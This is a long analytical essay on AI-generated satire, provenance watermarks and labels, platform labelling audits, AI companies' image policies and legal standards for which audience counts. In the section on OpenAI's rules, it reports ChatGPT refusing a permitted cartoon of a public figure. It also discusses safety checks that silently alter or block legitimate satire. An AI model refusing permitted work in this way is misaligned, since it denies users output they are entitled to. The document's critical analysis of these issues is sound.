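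For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that had not improved since October. Whether a post was labelled depended on the tool, the platform and even the device used to upload it.

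The Washington Post had earlier uploaded one AI video to eight platforms. PodcastVideos, a site for podcasters, reports that only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, and that its notice was hard to find. One video is a tiny sample, but the result is in line with Indicator's.

These tests gave platforms an easier task than reshared satire does, because the testers posted files straight from the generator, with every signal still in place. A clip that a stranger has screen-recorded has fewer signals left, so platforms presumably label fewer such clips.

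The figures are also partly out of date, because both audits came before YouTube's automatic labelling and the EU's marking duty. A new audit could well find higher rates.

### Lost, unread or not shown

An unlabelled post doesn't prove that the data disappeared. A signal can fail at three points, and each needs a different repair.

The generator may never have added the signal, or may have added one that other companies don't look for. Indicator reported in March that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its Meta AI site, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta AI instead used IPTC's "Digital Source Type" field in the image's ordinary metadata. According to IPTC, Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI's images and videos did much better, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube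 labelled all of them. Labels can therefore work at the first upload if the generator and the platform use the same standard.

A platform may remove provenance data when it processes an upload. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a guide for advertisers, says that most upload systems still strip embedded metadata. TikTok works around this by adding its own invisible watermark to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. If somebody downloads such a video and reposts it on TikTok, the company's software can look for the watermark, but the watermark doesn't help on platforms that cannot detect it.

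A platform may read a provenance signal and still show viewers nothing. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped found the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Better watermarks cannot solve that problem. Last March the Oversight Board asked Meta to make Content Credentials "clearly and consistently visible" wherever they exist, and expressed concern at reports that Meta was labelling only some of the output of its own AI tools.

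### Can the data record that a work is satire?

Content Credentials mainly record how a file was made. For an AI video, C2PA's guidance has the tool enter a "created" action and a source type that means a trained model produced the work. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) covers newly generated works, AI changes to existing works and human edits of AI works separately, and describes an assertion for AI disclosure. The sample detector result on OpenAI's developer page *Content provenance* similarly lists the issuer, the model and the time.

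A statement that the funeral video is satire describes the maker's purpose. It fits most naturally in the kind of extra assertion that the Creator Assertions Working Group defines, which lets creators express their "intent about their content". The working group builds on C2PA's standard, so the statement could travel with the file in the same signed package.

The signature would not make the statement true, however. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Writing assertions and actions*, classes information that a person types in as "gathered", meaning that the signer passes it on without vouching for it. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, likewise aims to check only that the data are intact, correctly formed and tied to the file, without judging whether they are "good" or "bad". A viewer could therefore be sure that nobody had altered the words "this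 is satire" since they were signed, but a hoaxer could have signed them.

Content Authenticity Initiative documentation from 2024 describes an older type of entry, the "creative work" assertion, which marks a file as the product of creative effort, such as an original photograph or artwork. This comes close to a label for fiction but doesn't separate fiction from fact, because a press photograph of a real funeral and an AI video of a coin's funeral would both qualify.

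Credentials can link a copy to an earlier version of the file, as in the newspaper example, but the caption that made the joke clear belongs to the post, not the file. A satirist could add the caption or the post's address to the metadata, but once a platform strips the credentials, the stranger's copy has no record of an earlier version.

### When "AI-generated" sounds like "false"

In June 2025 Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated, but the Oversight Board notes that an attack on the prison had taken place. A viewer who took "AI-generated" to mean "false" would have wrongly concluded that there was no attack.

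Germani and Spitale think this confusion is likely whenever platforms turn a watermark into a visible label. A watermark records that a model produced something, but not whether the content is accurate, who checked it or what the maker wanted. With satire, viewers can also make the opposite mistake and take a labelled clip for a re-enactment of something real.

Germani and Spitale also object that the label hides human work. Their examples include an artist who paints over an AI sketch. Meta's Stable Signature, a watermark for images, remains however much a person reworks the picture, so software would still attribute the finished work to the model. If the artist's changes happen to destroy a weaker watermark, a detector may treat the picture as entirely human. Neither result reflects how much the artist and the model each contributed. Germani and Spitale add that they drafted and revised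 the paper itself with AI tools.

Their objection is persuasive for cartoons, essays and retouched photographs. It is weaker for a cloned voice of a real politician, because listeners need to know that AI was involved, even if a person wrote every word of the script. More specific labels could avoid some of the trouble. "AI voice" is more informative than "AI info", and the Code encourages providers to record which operations their systems performed on a file, such as removing an object.

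Labels can also wrongly mark human work as synthetic, if a detector errs or somebody forges a watermark. A politician who wanted to dismiss real footage could point to a forged watermark. Signed credentials offer some protection because forging them requires a trusted company's key, but a forger can leave them out and rely on the watermark alone.

### What an unlabelled video is worth

Germani and Spitale warn that labelling some AI videos may make the rest look genuine. In a hypothetical feed of 100 real and 100 AI videos with no labels, half the videos are AI-made. If the platform labels 67 of the AI videos, the rate LinkedIn and Pinterest reached in March, and none of the real ones, 133 videos have no label, and 33 of those, about a quarter, are AI-made. Viewers could then reasonably trust an unlabelled video a little more than before, but they still couldn't assume it was real.

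At Instagram's rate, the platform would label about 14 of the 100 AI-made videos, and the other 86 would make up 46% of the 186 unlabelled videos. The absence of a label would then be almost no evidence that a video is real. A viewer who doesn't know which platform labels well cannot tell these situations apart. The danger is greatest with screen recordings, which are less likely to be labelled than the originals and therefore look more like real footage.

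When OpenAI's public detector finds no metadata or watermark in an image, it does not rule out that the image came from OpenAI's tools, since somebody may have removed the signals. A platform that shows no label does not warn its viewers of this possibility.

### Do viewers notice, and do they believe what they see?

Ide and colleagues interviewed 28 people, 15 sighted and 13 blind or with low vision, and watched them look through AI-made posts from YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Both groups frequently overlooked the platforms' own labels and paid more attention to titles, descriptions, hashtags and comments, which were more visible and familiar. The platforms put their labels in different places, and some participants found the provenance details unclear or were overwhelmed by other information.

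This result is awkward for satire, because the cues that people read disappear when a stranger reuploads the video. Software can restore the platform's label to the new post, but people tend to miss that label.

Visible labels, such as words in the corner of a video, did little for the blind participants because they relied mainly on sound and their usual assistive software. Ide and colleagues also cite research in which warning labels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok were ineffective for 72.4% of visually impaired users. A spoken notice would reach these viewers and survive a screen recording that included sound, but it would also interrupt the joke.

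Interviews with 28 people can show why someone misses a label, but not how much a label changes what people believe or share. People who know that a study is about AI also probably look harder than usual. Lin found that a general warning about satire did not stop repetition from making headlines seem truer, although a label on a particular joke might work better.

Provenance badges might also lead people to trust content they shouldn't. Ide and colleagues report earlier findings that people often confuse the credibility of the provenance data with the credibility of the content. A badge that names a well-known company as the signer could lend credibility to a fake speech, much as the BBC's name did to false WhatsApp messages, even though the company has confirmed only that its model made the file.

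Makers also have a reason to avoid disclosure. Messer argued in 2024, as Germani and Spitale recount, that using AI can lower the authenticity and value people see in an artwork, and that many artists therefore don't disclose it. For the same reason, a satirist may prefer a caption that says "satire" and does not mention AI.

### Marking satire that will travel

The satirist with the minister's funeral video could put a visible label inside the picture. This is the only option that needs no cooperation from platforms, and the label survives a screenshot. The wording matters, since an account on X presented the Kai Trump clip as family news even though it was labeled "AI-generated". "AI satire", with the maker's name, would have given viewers more information. The Code encourages providers to build a button into their tools that adds a visible label when a user creates a work, which would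 make labeling easy.

A visible satire label weakens the joke, especially a deadpan one, and a mark discreet enough to avoid this is easy to crop out. Readers of another language may not understand the word "satire", and a hoaxer can put the same word on a fake.

A picture could carry a link to its source instead of a full explanation, either as a record in the credentials or as the maker's handle in small letters. Viewers who follow the link find the original caption and the maker's other work, which explain the joke far better than a one-word label. But most people scrolling through a feed will not follow it, and the original may be gone, as when the user who posted the Péter Magyar video deleted it. A link can also expose satirists to the people they mock. C2PA strongly encourages toolmakers to let creators control whether certain provenance data go into a file, so anonymous satirists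 can leave out their names, but then nobody can trace the picture to its source.

Platforms could instead recognise each copy by its watermark or fingerprint and attach the label again. This leaves the picture alone and requires nothing from the person who reposts it. It is also the most expensive option to run, because each platform has to compare every upload with a store of known works, including works that first appeared elsewhere. Matching software also makes mistakes. If a television report shows five seconds of the funeral video, the platform might match the two and label the whole report as AI-made.

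The label's wording is also difficult, because "Satire" would be wrong on a copy posted as news. A statement about the work's history, such as "First posted as satire by this account on 4 March", would be true of every copy, whatever its new caption. But people would have to check that history, because a hoaxer could post a fake as satire on an obscure account and spread it as news an hour later. People check more slowly than a video spreads. On a small forum with no matching software, the minister's funeral would still appear without any label.

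## What should an AI model do when asked for fiction that could pass for real?

Platforms deal with a fake after somebody has posted it. The company whose AI model makes the fake can act earlier, but with less information. The model receives the request, which may include the word "parody", and perhaps an uploaded picture and the earlier conversation, but not the caption, the account that will post the result, or any later copies.

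The person who requests a realistic fake is the only viewer certain to know it is invented. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the judge could ask what the person who had questioned the chatbot would believe. Applying that test to a requested fake would make nearly every output look harmless, because the people it might fool see it later.

Three people might each ask an AI model for something only to make a joke. The first asks for a picture of a politician riding a dragon, and the dragon shows that the picture is fictional. The second asks for a photorealistic picture of the politician slapping a rival, which could really happen in most parliaments. The third asks for a mock news report that quotes a real person. The report may be plainly absurd as a whole, but anybody can copy the quotation without the rest.

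### What OpenAI's rules allow

In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT through GPT-4o. The feature could make photorealistic pictures and reliably put text in them, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the feature's rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. Jang found public figures tricky because the lines "blur between news, satire, and the interests of the person being depicted". She did not want staff to decide who was "important enough" for protection, so OpenAI let anyone its models could depict opt out.

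An opt-out list blocks requests based on who is in the picture, whether or not the picture would fool anyone. It forbids the dragon picture if the politician has opted out, and doesn't block the slap picture otherwise. It also lets the target of a joke veto it, which libel law does not, and a politician who hates mockery has every reason to do so. The list doesn't help people who have never heard of the opt-out form, and a commenter on Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

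The August 2025 version of OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* included the opt-out form and banned editing pictures of real individuals without their explicit consent. It also barred users from making pictures to impersonate, harass or otherwise harm the person depicted. This last rule depends on the user's purpose. A satirist who wants the slap as a comment on a bitter debate could fairly say that it does not apply, but a stranger could still mistake the picture for a news photograph a day later.

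The model did not always follow the written policy. In spring 2025 a writer for GZERO Media asked ChatGPT for a cartoon of Donald Trump. It replied that it could not make images of real people, including public figures, and offered a fictional or stylised character inspired by "a certain persona". The policy allowed public figures, and a cartoon is about the least deceptive form such a request can take. The substitute would have left out the person the joke was about. This was one attempt, so it does not show how often such refusals happened.

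OpenAI's language became firmer as its images became more realistic. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published on 8 September, warns that the new model's realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including political images of real people, places or events. Such images break the company's usage policies. The image of the slap would presumably break them too, since the card makes no exception for satire.

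The card mentions satire only once, in a footnote to a group of test categories that OpenAI thinks its systems should guard against. The footnote lists "religious satire" beside fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, but does not specify what kind of religious satire it means. A cartoon of a prophet may offend many people but is unlikely to pass for a photograph, so deception cannot be the reason for guarding against it. Jang had urged colleagues to check whether their discomfort came from personal opinion or from a risk of real harm, and that check would be useful here.

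### The Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. This version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the people affected.

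Honesty, in this account, means being truthful about what the model knows and does. A model that writes a mock news report on request deceives nobody in the conversation, so the harm to later readers falls under the second value. It is foreseeable that a copy will circulate without its original context. But faithfulness to the person's intent favors making the report realistic, since they asked for a joke that may depend on looking real.

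The Spec has to settle such conflicts, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, doubts that the new examples help much. In many of them, several considerations already dictate the answer, so they teach little about difficult cases. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A company that relies on rules needs one for realistic satire, while a company that relies on character depends on the model to recognise the problem without one.

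Deliberate campaigns are an easier case. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) barred the use of its models for manipulation or for eroding civic participation, and Mowshowitz found the Spec's red lines unchanged a year later. A single joke about a politician falls far short of either.

### Five ways to answer

A developer has at least five options for requests like these.

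| Response | Politician on a dragon | Photorealistic slap | Mock news report with a quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Loses a harmless joke | Prevents the fake and the satire | Prevents the false quotation and the satire |
| Allow as asked | Little risk | A stripped copy looks like a press photograph | The quotation can circulate alone |
| Allow with a mark in the picture | Adds little | Helps until somebody crops it | Helps a screenshot of the page, but not a retyped quotation |
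| Steer towards an unmistakable style | Hardly changes it | A cartoon keeps the point but loses the shock | An absurd quotation is safer than a plausible one |
| Judge the output as if seen alone | Allow | Change, mark or decline it, depending on the harm | Rewrite the quotation and keep the rest |

Refusing is the simplest option, but it treats an obviously fictional dragon the same as a slap that could pass for real. Jang admitted that broad restrictions always feel safest to a company, but argued that this overlooks everyday humour and the things people never get to make. Refusing also doesn't stop someone who can draw the scene themselves.

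A model that produces whatever fiction it is asked for respects the person asking, who may plan to caption it carefully. But later viewers then depend on that caption staying attached.

A visible mark in the picture requires the least from the satirist, although any mark weakens a deadpan joke. The Images 2.5 card lists only signed metadata and an invisible watermark, so someone who came across the slap image on a forum would see nothing unusual. Text is harder to mark, because a retyped quotation carries no trace of the page it came from.

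Steering changes the work so that its content shows it is fictional. For example, the politician could slap the rival with a metre-long trout in front of a cheering jury of penguins, and the penguins would be hard to crop out. The drawback is that some satire needs realism, because its point is that the real person might well do what it shows.

### Judging an output as if seen alone

Under the fifth option, the model considers only the output itself, ignoring the conversation, the caption, the account name and the platform's notice. It should give little weight to a mark near the edge, since cropping easily removes it. If people who came across what remains would not take it for a real event, recording or statement, the model can make it, however rude it is.

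If people would mistake the output for real, the model has to estimate how much harm the mistake would do. That depends on what the output accuses somebody of, whether a correction could arrive in time, and whether anyone might act on it. A photorealistic image of a politician dropping an ice cream might fool everybody and hurt nobody. A fake of the same politician announcing that a polling station has closed could lead people to miss their chance to vote that day. The model can make the first but should decline the second, even if the person asking finds it funny.

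The slap falls between them. Many people would believe it, and it shows an assault, but the supposed victim can say that it never happened. A model might reasonably make it with a prominent mark, or suggest the trout instead. Just before an election, when there is little time for a denial, declining the realistic version would be easier to defend.

For the mock news report, the model has to apply the test to the parts as well as the whole, because readers share excerpts. In the American satire survey, some people firmly believed invented remarks that they had read without the surrounding joke. If a report quotes a finance minister as saying "We will cut pensions by a tenth", people can mistake that sentence for real news when it is shared alone. They are much less likely to believe "We will pay pensions in soup". The satirist can still put the real policy in the next paragraph.

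This test is stricter than the one the EU's AI Act applies to publishers, who can take into account the setting in which they publish. The model usually has only the request. It could ask where the picture will appear, but it cannot check the answer, which would not apply to later copies anyway.

### Checking the request or the picture

OpenAI's image system already includes a step that resembles the seen-alone test. Software checks the request before the image model receives it. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks the input text and images, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This model looks for policy breaches in general and also considers the purpose of the request.

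OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published on 21 April, compares checks on requests with checks on the images themselves. The company ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images of every kind, and 685 of the resulting images broke its rules. The check on images would have caught more of these than the check on requests, 87% compared with 77%. In "thinking" mode, where the system reasons before it draws, the figures were 77% and 48%. The company did not publish separate figures for political images in this comparison.

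OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture. Before the checks, 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22% in the faster mode. After the checks, about 99% of outputs from each mode were safe. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company adopted the same approach, called safe completion, in its Model Spec in September 2025, replacing its older style of refusal.

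A satirist who asks for a slap and gets a frosty handshake has lost the joke and may not know why. The current Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants. It recommends pointing out consequences the person may have overlooked and leaving the decision with them, and gives the example of an angry email the sender might regret. For the slap, the model would mention that the picture could pass for a news photograph once the caption is gone, offer the trout, and let the person choose, unless the harm is too serious for that.

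### What the published tests measured

OpenAI's September card has a separate row for political images. The company again used prompts written to produce forbidden pictures, and ran them through Images 2.0 and two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare.

| System | Made a safe image | Blocked an unsafe image | Showed an unsafe image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
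| Images 2.5 Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
| Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |

The percentages in the last column are what one, two and three images out of 282 would give, and OpenAI notes that none of the differences is statistically significant, so they do not establish a steady improvement. In the mixed group that includes religious satire and fabricated depictions of real people, the newer systems showed an unsafe image about 1.6% of the time and blocked more than a fifth of the attempts.

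The figures come from an automated grader that applied the company's own safety rules, so they do not measure how many viewers a picture would fool. The test also used a fixed set of hostile prompts, which differ from what ordinary users ask for.

The first column is hard to interpret from a satirist's point of view. Nine in ten prompts for a forbidden political image produced an acceptable one, but the card doesn't show how many of these images kept the idea and lost only the realism, and how many dropped the idea altogether.

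The cards also don't report how often the system refuses legitimate satire, since every test prompt aimed at something forbidden. This matters because harmless requests are probably far more common. Suppose 1,000 people ask for pictures of politicians, and 50 of them want something that breaks the rules. Checks that catch 96% of forbidden images, the combined rate for Images 2.0 in its faster mode, would stop 48. If the same checks wrongly stopped 5% of the other 950 requests (an invented figure), they would also block about 48 harmless pictures. A company that published only the 96% figure would seem to have a nearly perfect system.

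The second number would not be hard to measure. A tester could collect a few hundred cartoons, caricatures and absurd scenes that satirists have published, ask the model for something similar, and count the refusals. People who know the originals could then judge whether the pictures the model produced still conveyed the joke.

For text, *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models followed the rules their makers published, using other models as judges. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on its company's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on the Model Spec but did worse on some important rules, including avoiding political manipulation. The judge here came from the same company as the model under test, so the scores reflect how consistently a company's models interpret its rules. They are also dated, since OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026. Of these rules,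 the one against political manipulation comes closest to covering the mock news report, but a model could follow it perfectly and still write a spoof that misleads people when somebody quotes one line.

### Objections to the seen-alone test

Jang's main worry was that employees of AI companies would end up deciding what people may create. Satire makes this worry sharper, because a company that decides what is funny enough to allow will sooner or later be deciding which politicians people may laugh at. The seen-alone test avoids judging humor, since a good joke and a bad one get the same answer if they look equally real, but it still requires political judgments. How plausible a fake quotation seems depends on what one thinks of the person quoted, and a model that rates one party's leaders as more capable of corruption would treat jokes about them as riskier. A developer could check for this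 bias by swapping the names in otherwise identical requests and comparing the answers.

Another objection is that people can remove whatever marks a model adds. That is a good reason to prefer changing the content itself, but a weaker reason to add no mark, since people who reshare carelessly rarely bother to remove one.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), which introduced a video model on 30 September 2025, now carries a notice that the Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that xAI and Google continued with video in the meantime. The dancing video of Susan Dell appeared nearly six months after Sora closed, and its maker had used Seedance 2.5. One company's absence or restraint doesn't keep realistic fakes off the internet, because a determined hoaxer will choose whichever tool allows them.

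The makers of most satire, unlike hoaxers, use the tool already on their phone and take the first good result, so its defaults matter. If a popular tool suggested the trout, many people would accept it, and their pictures would do less damage if they lost their captions. The argument that people can use other tools is strongest against refusals, which send the satirist elsewhere with the same request, and weaker against a suggestion the satirist can turn down.

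The last objection is that somebody will believe anything. If a single credulous viewer were enough to fail the test, a model could never make a realistic joke about a real person, and even a picture of a dragon might fail. The test avoids this problem only because harm is also a criterion. A few people believing a picture of a dropped ice cream is no reason to withhold it, but the same few would be a serious concern if the picture told them to drink bleach. Between those extremes, the number of people fooled matters a good deal, and a model can't measure that number when it makes the picture.

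## Whose understanding should the test use, and who should bear the duty?

Every rule about obvious fiction, including the seen-alone test for AI models, assumes an audience. Courts, legislators and platforms use four: the maker's intended audience, the ordinary reader, the audience the maker could reasonably foresee, and anyone who encounters the work without its caption or source.

### One joke, three groups of viewers

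Suppose a satirist posts an AI video, captioned "AI satire", of a real health minister announcing that hospitals will rent out waiting-room chairs by the hour. The satirist's 50,000 followers see it first, and 2% believe it. Reposts with the caption then reach another 200,000 users of the platform, and 10% believe it. Finally, someone downloads the video, and copies without the caption reach 2 million viewers, 25% of whom believe it.

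The video has now misled 1,000 followers, 20,000 other users and 500,000 viewers of stripped copies, a total of 521,000 people. The share misled is 2% among followers, 8.4% among followers and other users combined, and about 23% across all three groups.

| Audience | Where it applies | Share misled in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's intended audience | The *Esquire* and Evel Knievel rulings in American libel law | 2% |
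| The ordinary or reasonable reader | English libel law, most American libel cases, Minnesota's deepfake law, the EU's chatbot rule | Judges don't count |
| The reasonably foreseeable audience | The EU's label for deep fakes | 8.4%, or 23% if the maker should have foreseen the stripped copies |
| Anyone who meets the work alone | YouTube's and TikTok's rules on realistic content, the seen-alone test for AI models | 25% |

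A judge who imagines an ordinary viewer would probably still call the video obvious fiction despite the 521,000, because three-quarters of viewers recognize that it isn't real even without the caption.

The list of four mixes the question of how careful the viewer is with the question of what surrounds the work when the viewer sees it. Rules can combine the answers in different ways. Under the American law on intimate images, a reasonable person looks at the picture alone. English libel judges consider how a reasonable reader would understand each new post in its context, so the same reader could take the original as a joke and the copy as news.

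### The case for a demanding reader

In *Nobody's Fools*, Lidsky (2010) argues that American courts should go on assuming that people judge political speech rationally, even though psychologists have shown that they often don't. Part of the argument is practical. In a 2007 case about campaign advertising, Chief Justice John Roberts rejected any test based on how speech affects its audience, because lawsuits over it would need experts, cost a lot and deter people from speaking. Trademark judges do hear survey evidence on whether shoppers confuse two brands, and Lidsky thinks their experience is a warning. The two sides' experts contradict each other, and one court had to consider whether 7.6% of shoppers, just below the 8.4% in the example, was an "appreciable" number.

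Lidsky's larger worry is that the least sophisticated viewers would set the limits of public debate. In a 1970 case, a newspaper described a property developer's negotiations with a city council as "blackmail", and the developer sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper, holding that even a very careless reader would have recognised the exaggeration. If speakers had to guard against every possible misreading, they would avoid such words.

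This objection is serious. In one of the satire researchers' surveys, an average of 4% of respondents were sure that statements the researchers had made up were true. A satirist who fools only 2% of followers is below that level, so a rule that treated those 1,000 believers as decisive would forbid nearly all satire.

Lidsky also sees a demanding standard as a way to encourage people to read better. Negligence law does something similar by expecting reasonable care from everyone, including people who find it difficult. This argument works well for the satirist's followers, who could read the caption, but badly for viewers of the stripped copies, who had no caption to read.

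Lidsky responds to the psychological evidence by arguing that when many independent people make a judgment, their errors tend to cancel out. She concedes in a footnote that biases do not produce random errors, and the satire survey supports this, since people were more willing to believe jokes that hurt the other party. Even if errors did cancel out in general, that would not help the minister, because some people wrongly think she will charge for chairs and no one makes an offsetting mistake in her favor.

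Guessing what credulous viewers would believe is also unreliable. In *Defamation and the Moral Community*, Baker surveyed 3,000 randomly selected Australians and found a "third-person effect", meaning that people tend to think a publication influences others more than themselves. Baker concludes that defamation law consistently overestimates the harm to people's reputations. Someone who laughed at the chairs video would probably overestimate how many others believed it. This is a reason to measure belief where possible, and to distrust bare assertions that "people will think it's real".

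### The case for counting real viewers

The minister is harmed when half a million people think worse of her, even if they should have known better. Simons (2024), in *Defamatory in Whose Eyes?*, argues that people often shun others for irrational reasons and that the injury to reputation is still real. Courts should therefore ask whether a false statement appreciably lowers a person's standing among a substantial portion of the community. Simons allows a narrow exception where compensation would conflict with an important public policy, such as the laws against racial discrimination.

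This argument gives less support to counting than it first appears to, because Simons separates what a statement means from how people react to it. In one of Simons's examples, a concertgoer writes that the singer Brandi Carlile "stole $100 from me last night" and then explains that this was the price of the ticket. A reader who inferred a theft would be unreasonable, and Simons does not suggest that Carlile has a claim.

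Counting people who mistook a joke for fact also requires showing that they had no fair chance to understand it. Most people who saw the copies without the caption had no such chance, but the 1,000 followers did, because they had the caption in front of them.

Judges also disagree about how large a group has to be. Baker describes two rulings, decided within months of each other, on whether an accusation damages a reputation. Australia's highest court looked for a standard "common to society generally". An appeal court in New South Wales then held that calling a doctor an abortionist could be defamatory even if the abortions were lawful, because an "appreciable and reputable" section of the public would think less of the doctor. The 23% misled by the minister's video are far from a majority but could well be an appreciable section.

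Judging a work by its intended audience makes "it was only a joke" an easy excuse, because the maker chooses that audience and can describe it afterwards. A hoaxer could publish a fake video to a few hundred friends who know it is fake, put "satire" in the profile, and wait for someone to share it elsewhere. An intended-audience test would consider only those friends, almost none of whom were deceived.

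Erickson and Bunker nevertheless favour this test for statements that their audience would not take literally. They think speakers shouldn't have to guess which audience a court will later imagine, which is a fair point for a writer whose regular readers share a particular slang. But they also cite Barbara Jaffe, a New York judge who dismissed a libel claim against Donald Trump in 2017 while worrying that people might escape liability by putting their accusations in short tweets. A loose style can protect a speaker much as a claim to have been joking can.

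Judging the work alone would remove the excuse, and it would require marks on less satire than critics might fear. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined AI content in TikTok's search results, including satire of Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Most of it was photorealistic, but it showed politicians as toddlers or in other situations too implausible to seem real. Those videos would need no extra mark, but the chairs video would, because viewers could believe that a hospital would make such a charge.

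### When is resharing foreseeable?

A test based on the foreseeable audience needs a limit, because almost anyone can download a public post. If the possibility of a copy were enough, the foreseeable audience would always be everybody. The European Commission (2026) avoids this by considering the channels the maker meant to use.

British legislators chose a wider audience in *Communications offences*, a part of the Online Safety Act 2023. The "likely audience" of an online message includes anyone who would foreseeably see a later message that forwards or shares it. It is an offence to send information one knows to be false, without a reasonable excuse, intending to cause that audience non-trivial psychological or physical harm. According to Antoniou, the offence came into force on 31 January 2024 and its targets include internet trolls. Legislators could define the audience this broadly because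 the offence also requires knowledge and intent. The requirement of intended harm is the main protection for satirists.

For other purposes, a court or regulator could ask how likely it was that copies would spread, given what the maker knew. If a satirist's last five videos all ended up on other platforms without their captions, it is foreseeable that the sixth will too. Financial incentives also matter. Li and Banks describe a TikTok programme that rewards creators mainly for going viral, with a threshold of 100,000 views in 30 days as of August 2026. A satirist who hopes to qualify is counting on strangers to watch the video, unlike someone who sends a joke to forty friends in a private group.

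The maker should have to foresee only the usual kinds of damage, such as a lost caption, because nobody can plan for a stranger replacing the soundtrack.

### What trademark judges do about confusion after a sale

Trademark judges have dealt with something very like a stripped copy. A trader named Reed sold unofficial Arsenal football scarves from a stall with a notice saying that the goods were not official. The notice was an external cue that stayed at the stall when a scarf was sold. In a 2002 judgment, published by the online law library BAILII, the European Court of Justice found that the notice made no difference, because people who came across the scarves away from the stall might think the club had made them. CMS's *Arsenal win merchandising battle in the Court of Appeal*, a law firm's account, notes that nobody had proved any actual confusion.

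In June 2025, the UK Supreme Court considered confusion that arises after a sale, in a case about football boots. Iconix owns the sportswear brand UMBRO, and Dream Pairs sold shoes on Amazon and eBay with a logo that the trial judge thought only faintly similar to UMBRO's. The Court of Appeal found the two logos much more alike when someone looked down at the shoes on another person's feet.

The UK Supreme Court's summary of its ruling in *Iconix Luxembourg Holdings SARL (Respondent) v Dream Pairs Europe Inc and another* (2025) explains that confusion after a sale can infringe a trademark even if it never affects another purchase. Judges must imagine an average consumer, reasonably well informed and observant, who sees the logo in "realistic and representative" conditions. Dream Pairs still won because the trial judge had considered different viewing angles and could reasonably find confusion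 unlikely.

The libel rule on repetition leads to a different result, because a captioned joke contains no libel to repeat. Under the trademark approach, the satirist would be responsible for what the video conveys in a stranger's feed, just as Reed was responsible for what his scarves conveyed in the street.

Copying that approach in full would be a mistake. Lidsky explains that American judges sometimes assume a credulous audience for commercial speech but almost never for political speech. Trademark law also gives little weight to whether long lawsuits silence people. *Dream Pairs in Dream Land* (2025), by Bird & Bird, the law firm that represented Dream Pairs, warns that a seller may neither know nor control how goods look after a sale, and that the trademark owner need not prove any damage beyond the confusion itself. Under those rules, a satirist could lose a lawsuit because someone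 else carelessly downloaded the work.

The combination of a sensible viewer and realistic surroundings is worth borrowing. For a widely shared public video, those surroundings include watching it on a phone with no caption, but not watching a version that a hoaxer has re-dubbed.

### A more demanding reader for heavier penalties

Even with that combination, the chairs video might count as obvious fiction, because most people who saw it without a caption did not believe it. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of the decision. If the satirist faces damages or prison, the test should use a reasonable viewer. Lidsky's arguments are strongest in such cases, because an unclear standard with heavy penalties would silence people who had done nothing wrong.

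If the only consequence is a short label, the test can count an appreciable minority of actual viewers, because a wrong decision does the satirist little harm. No legal principle sets the exact figure. A threshold of 2% would cover nearly all satire, and one of 50% would leave out all 521,000 people in the example. About a tenth of the viewers of a widely seen copy would be a defensible threshold, and a platform could estimate the share with a short survey. In the United States, platforms would mostly have to do this voluntarily, since federal judges have rejected compulsory labels for political satire.

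### What each party knows and can cheaply do

Users disagree about who should disclose that AI made something. Some of the people Ide and colleagues interviewed gave platforms the main responsibility, others held creators fully accountable for what they publish, and some wanted both to share the duty. The platforms' own rules tend to put the responsibility on users. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that eight platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, specifically treat AI content as user content that must comply with their existing rules.

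A fairer division would give each party the part it has the knowledge to do and can do cheaply.

| Party | What it knows | What it usually doesn't know | A cheap duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | That the work is a joke, and who follows the account | Where copies will go | Put "AI satire" and a name in the picture if the work could pass for real |
| Model company | That AI made it | The caption and the audience | Embed a watermark, and suggest a less realistic version if a false belief could do serious harm |
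| Platform | How many people see each copy, and often that AI made it | Whether the person posting is joking | Put the AI label on matching copies, and have people check those that spread fast |
| Resharer | What they saw and what they are adding | Often, whether it is real | Use the repost button, and don't vouch for the work without checking |

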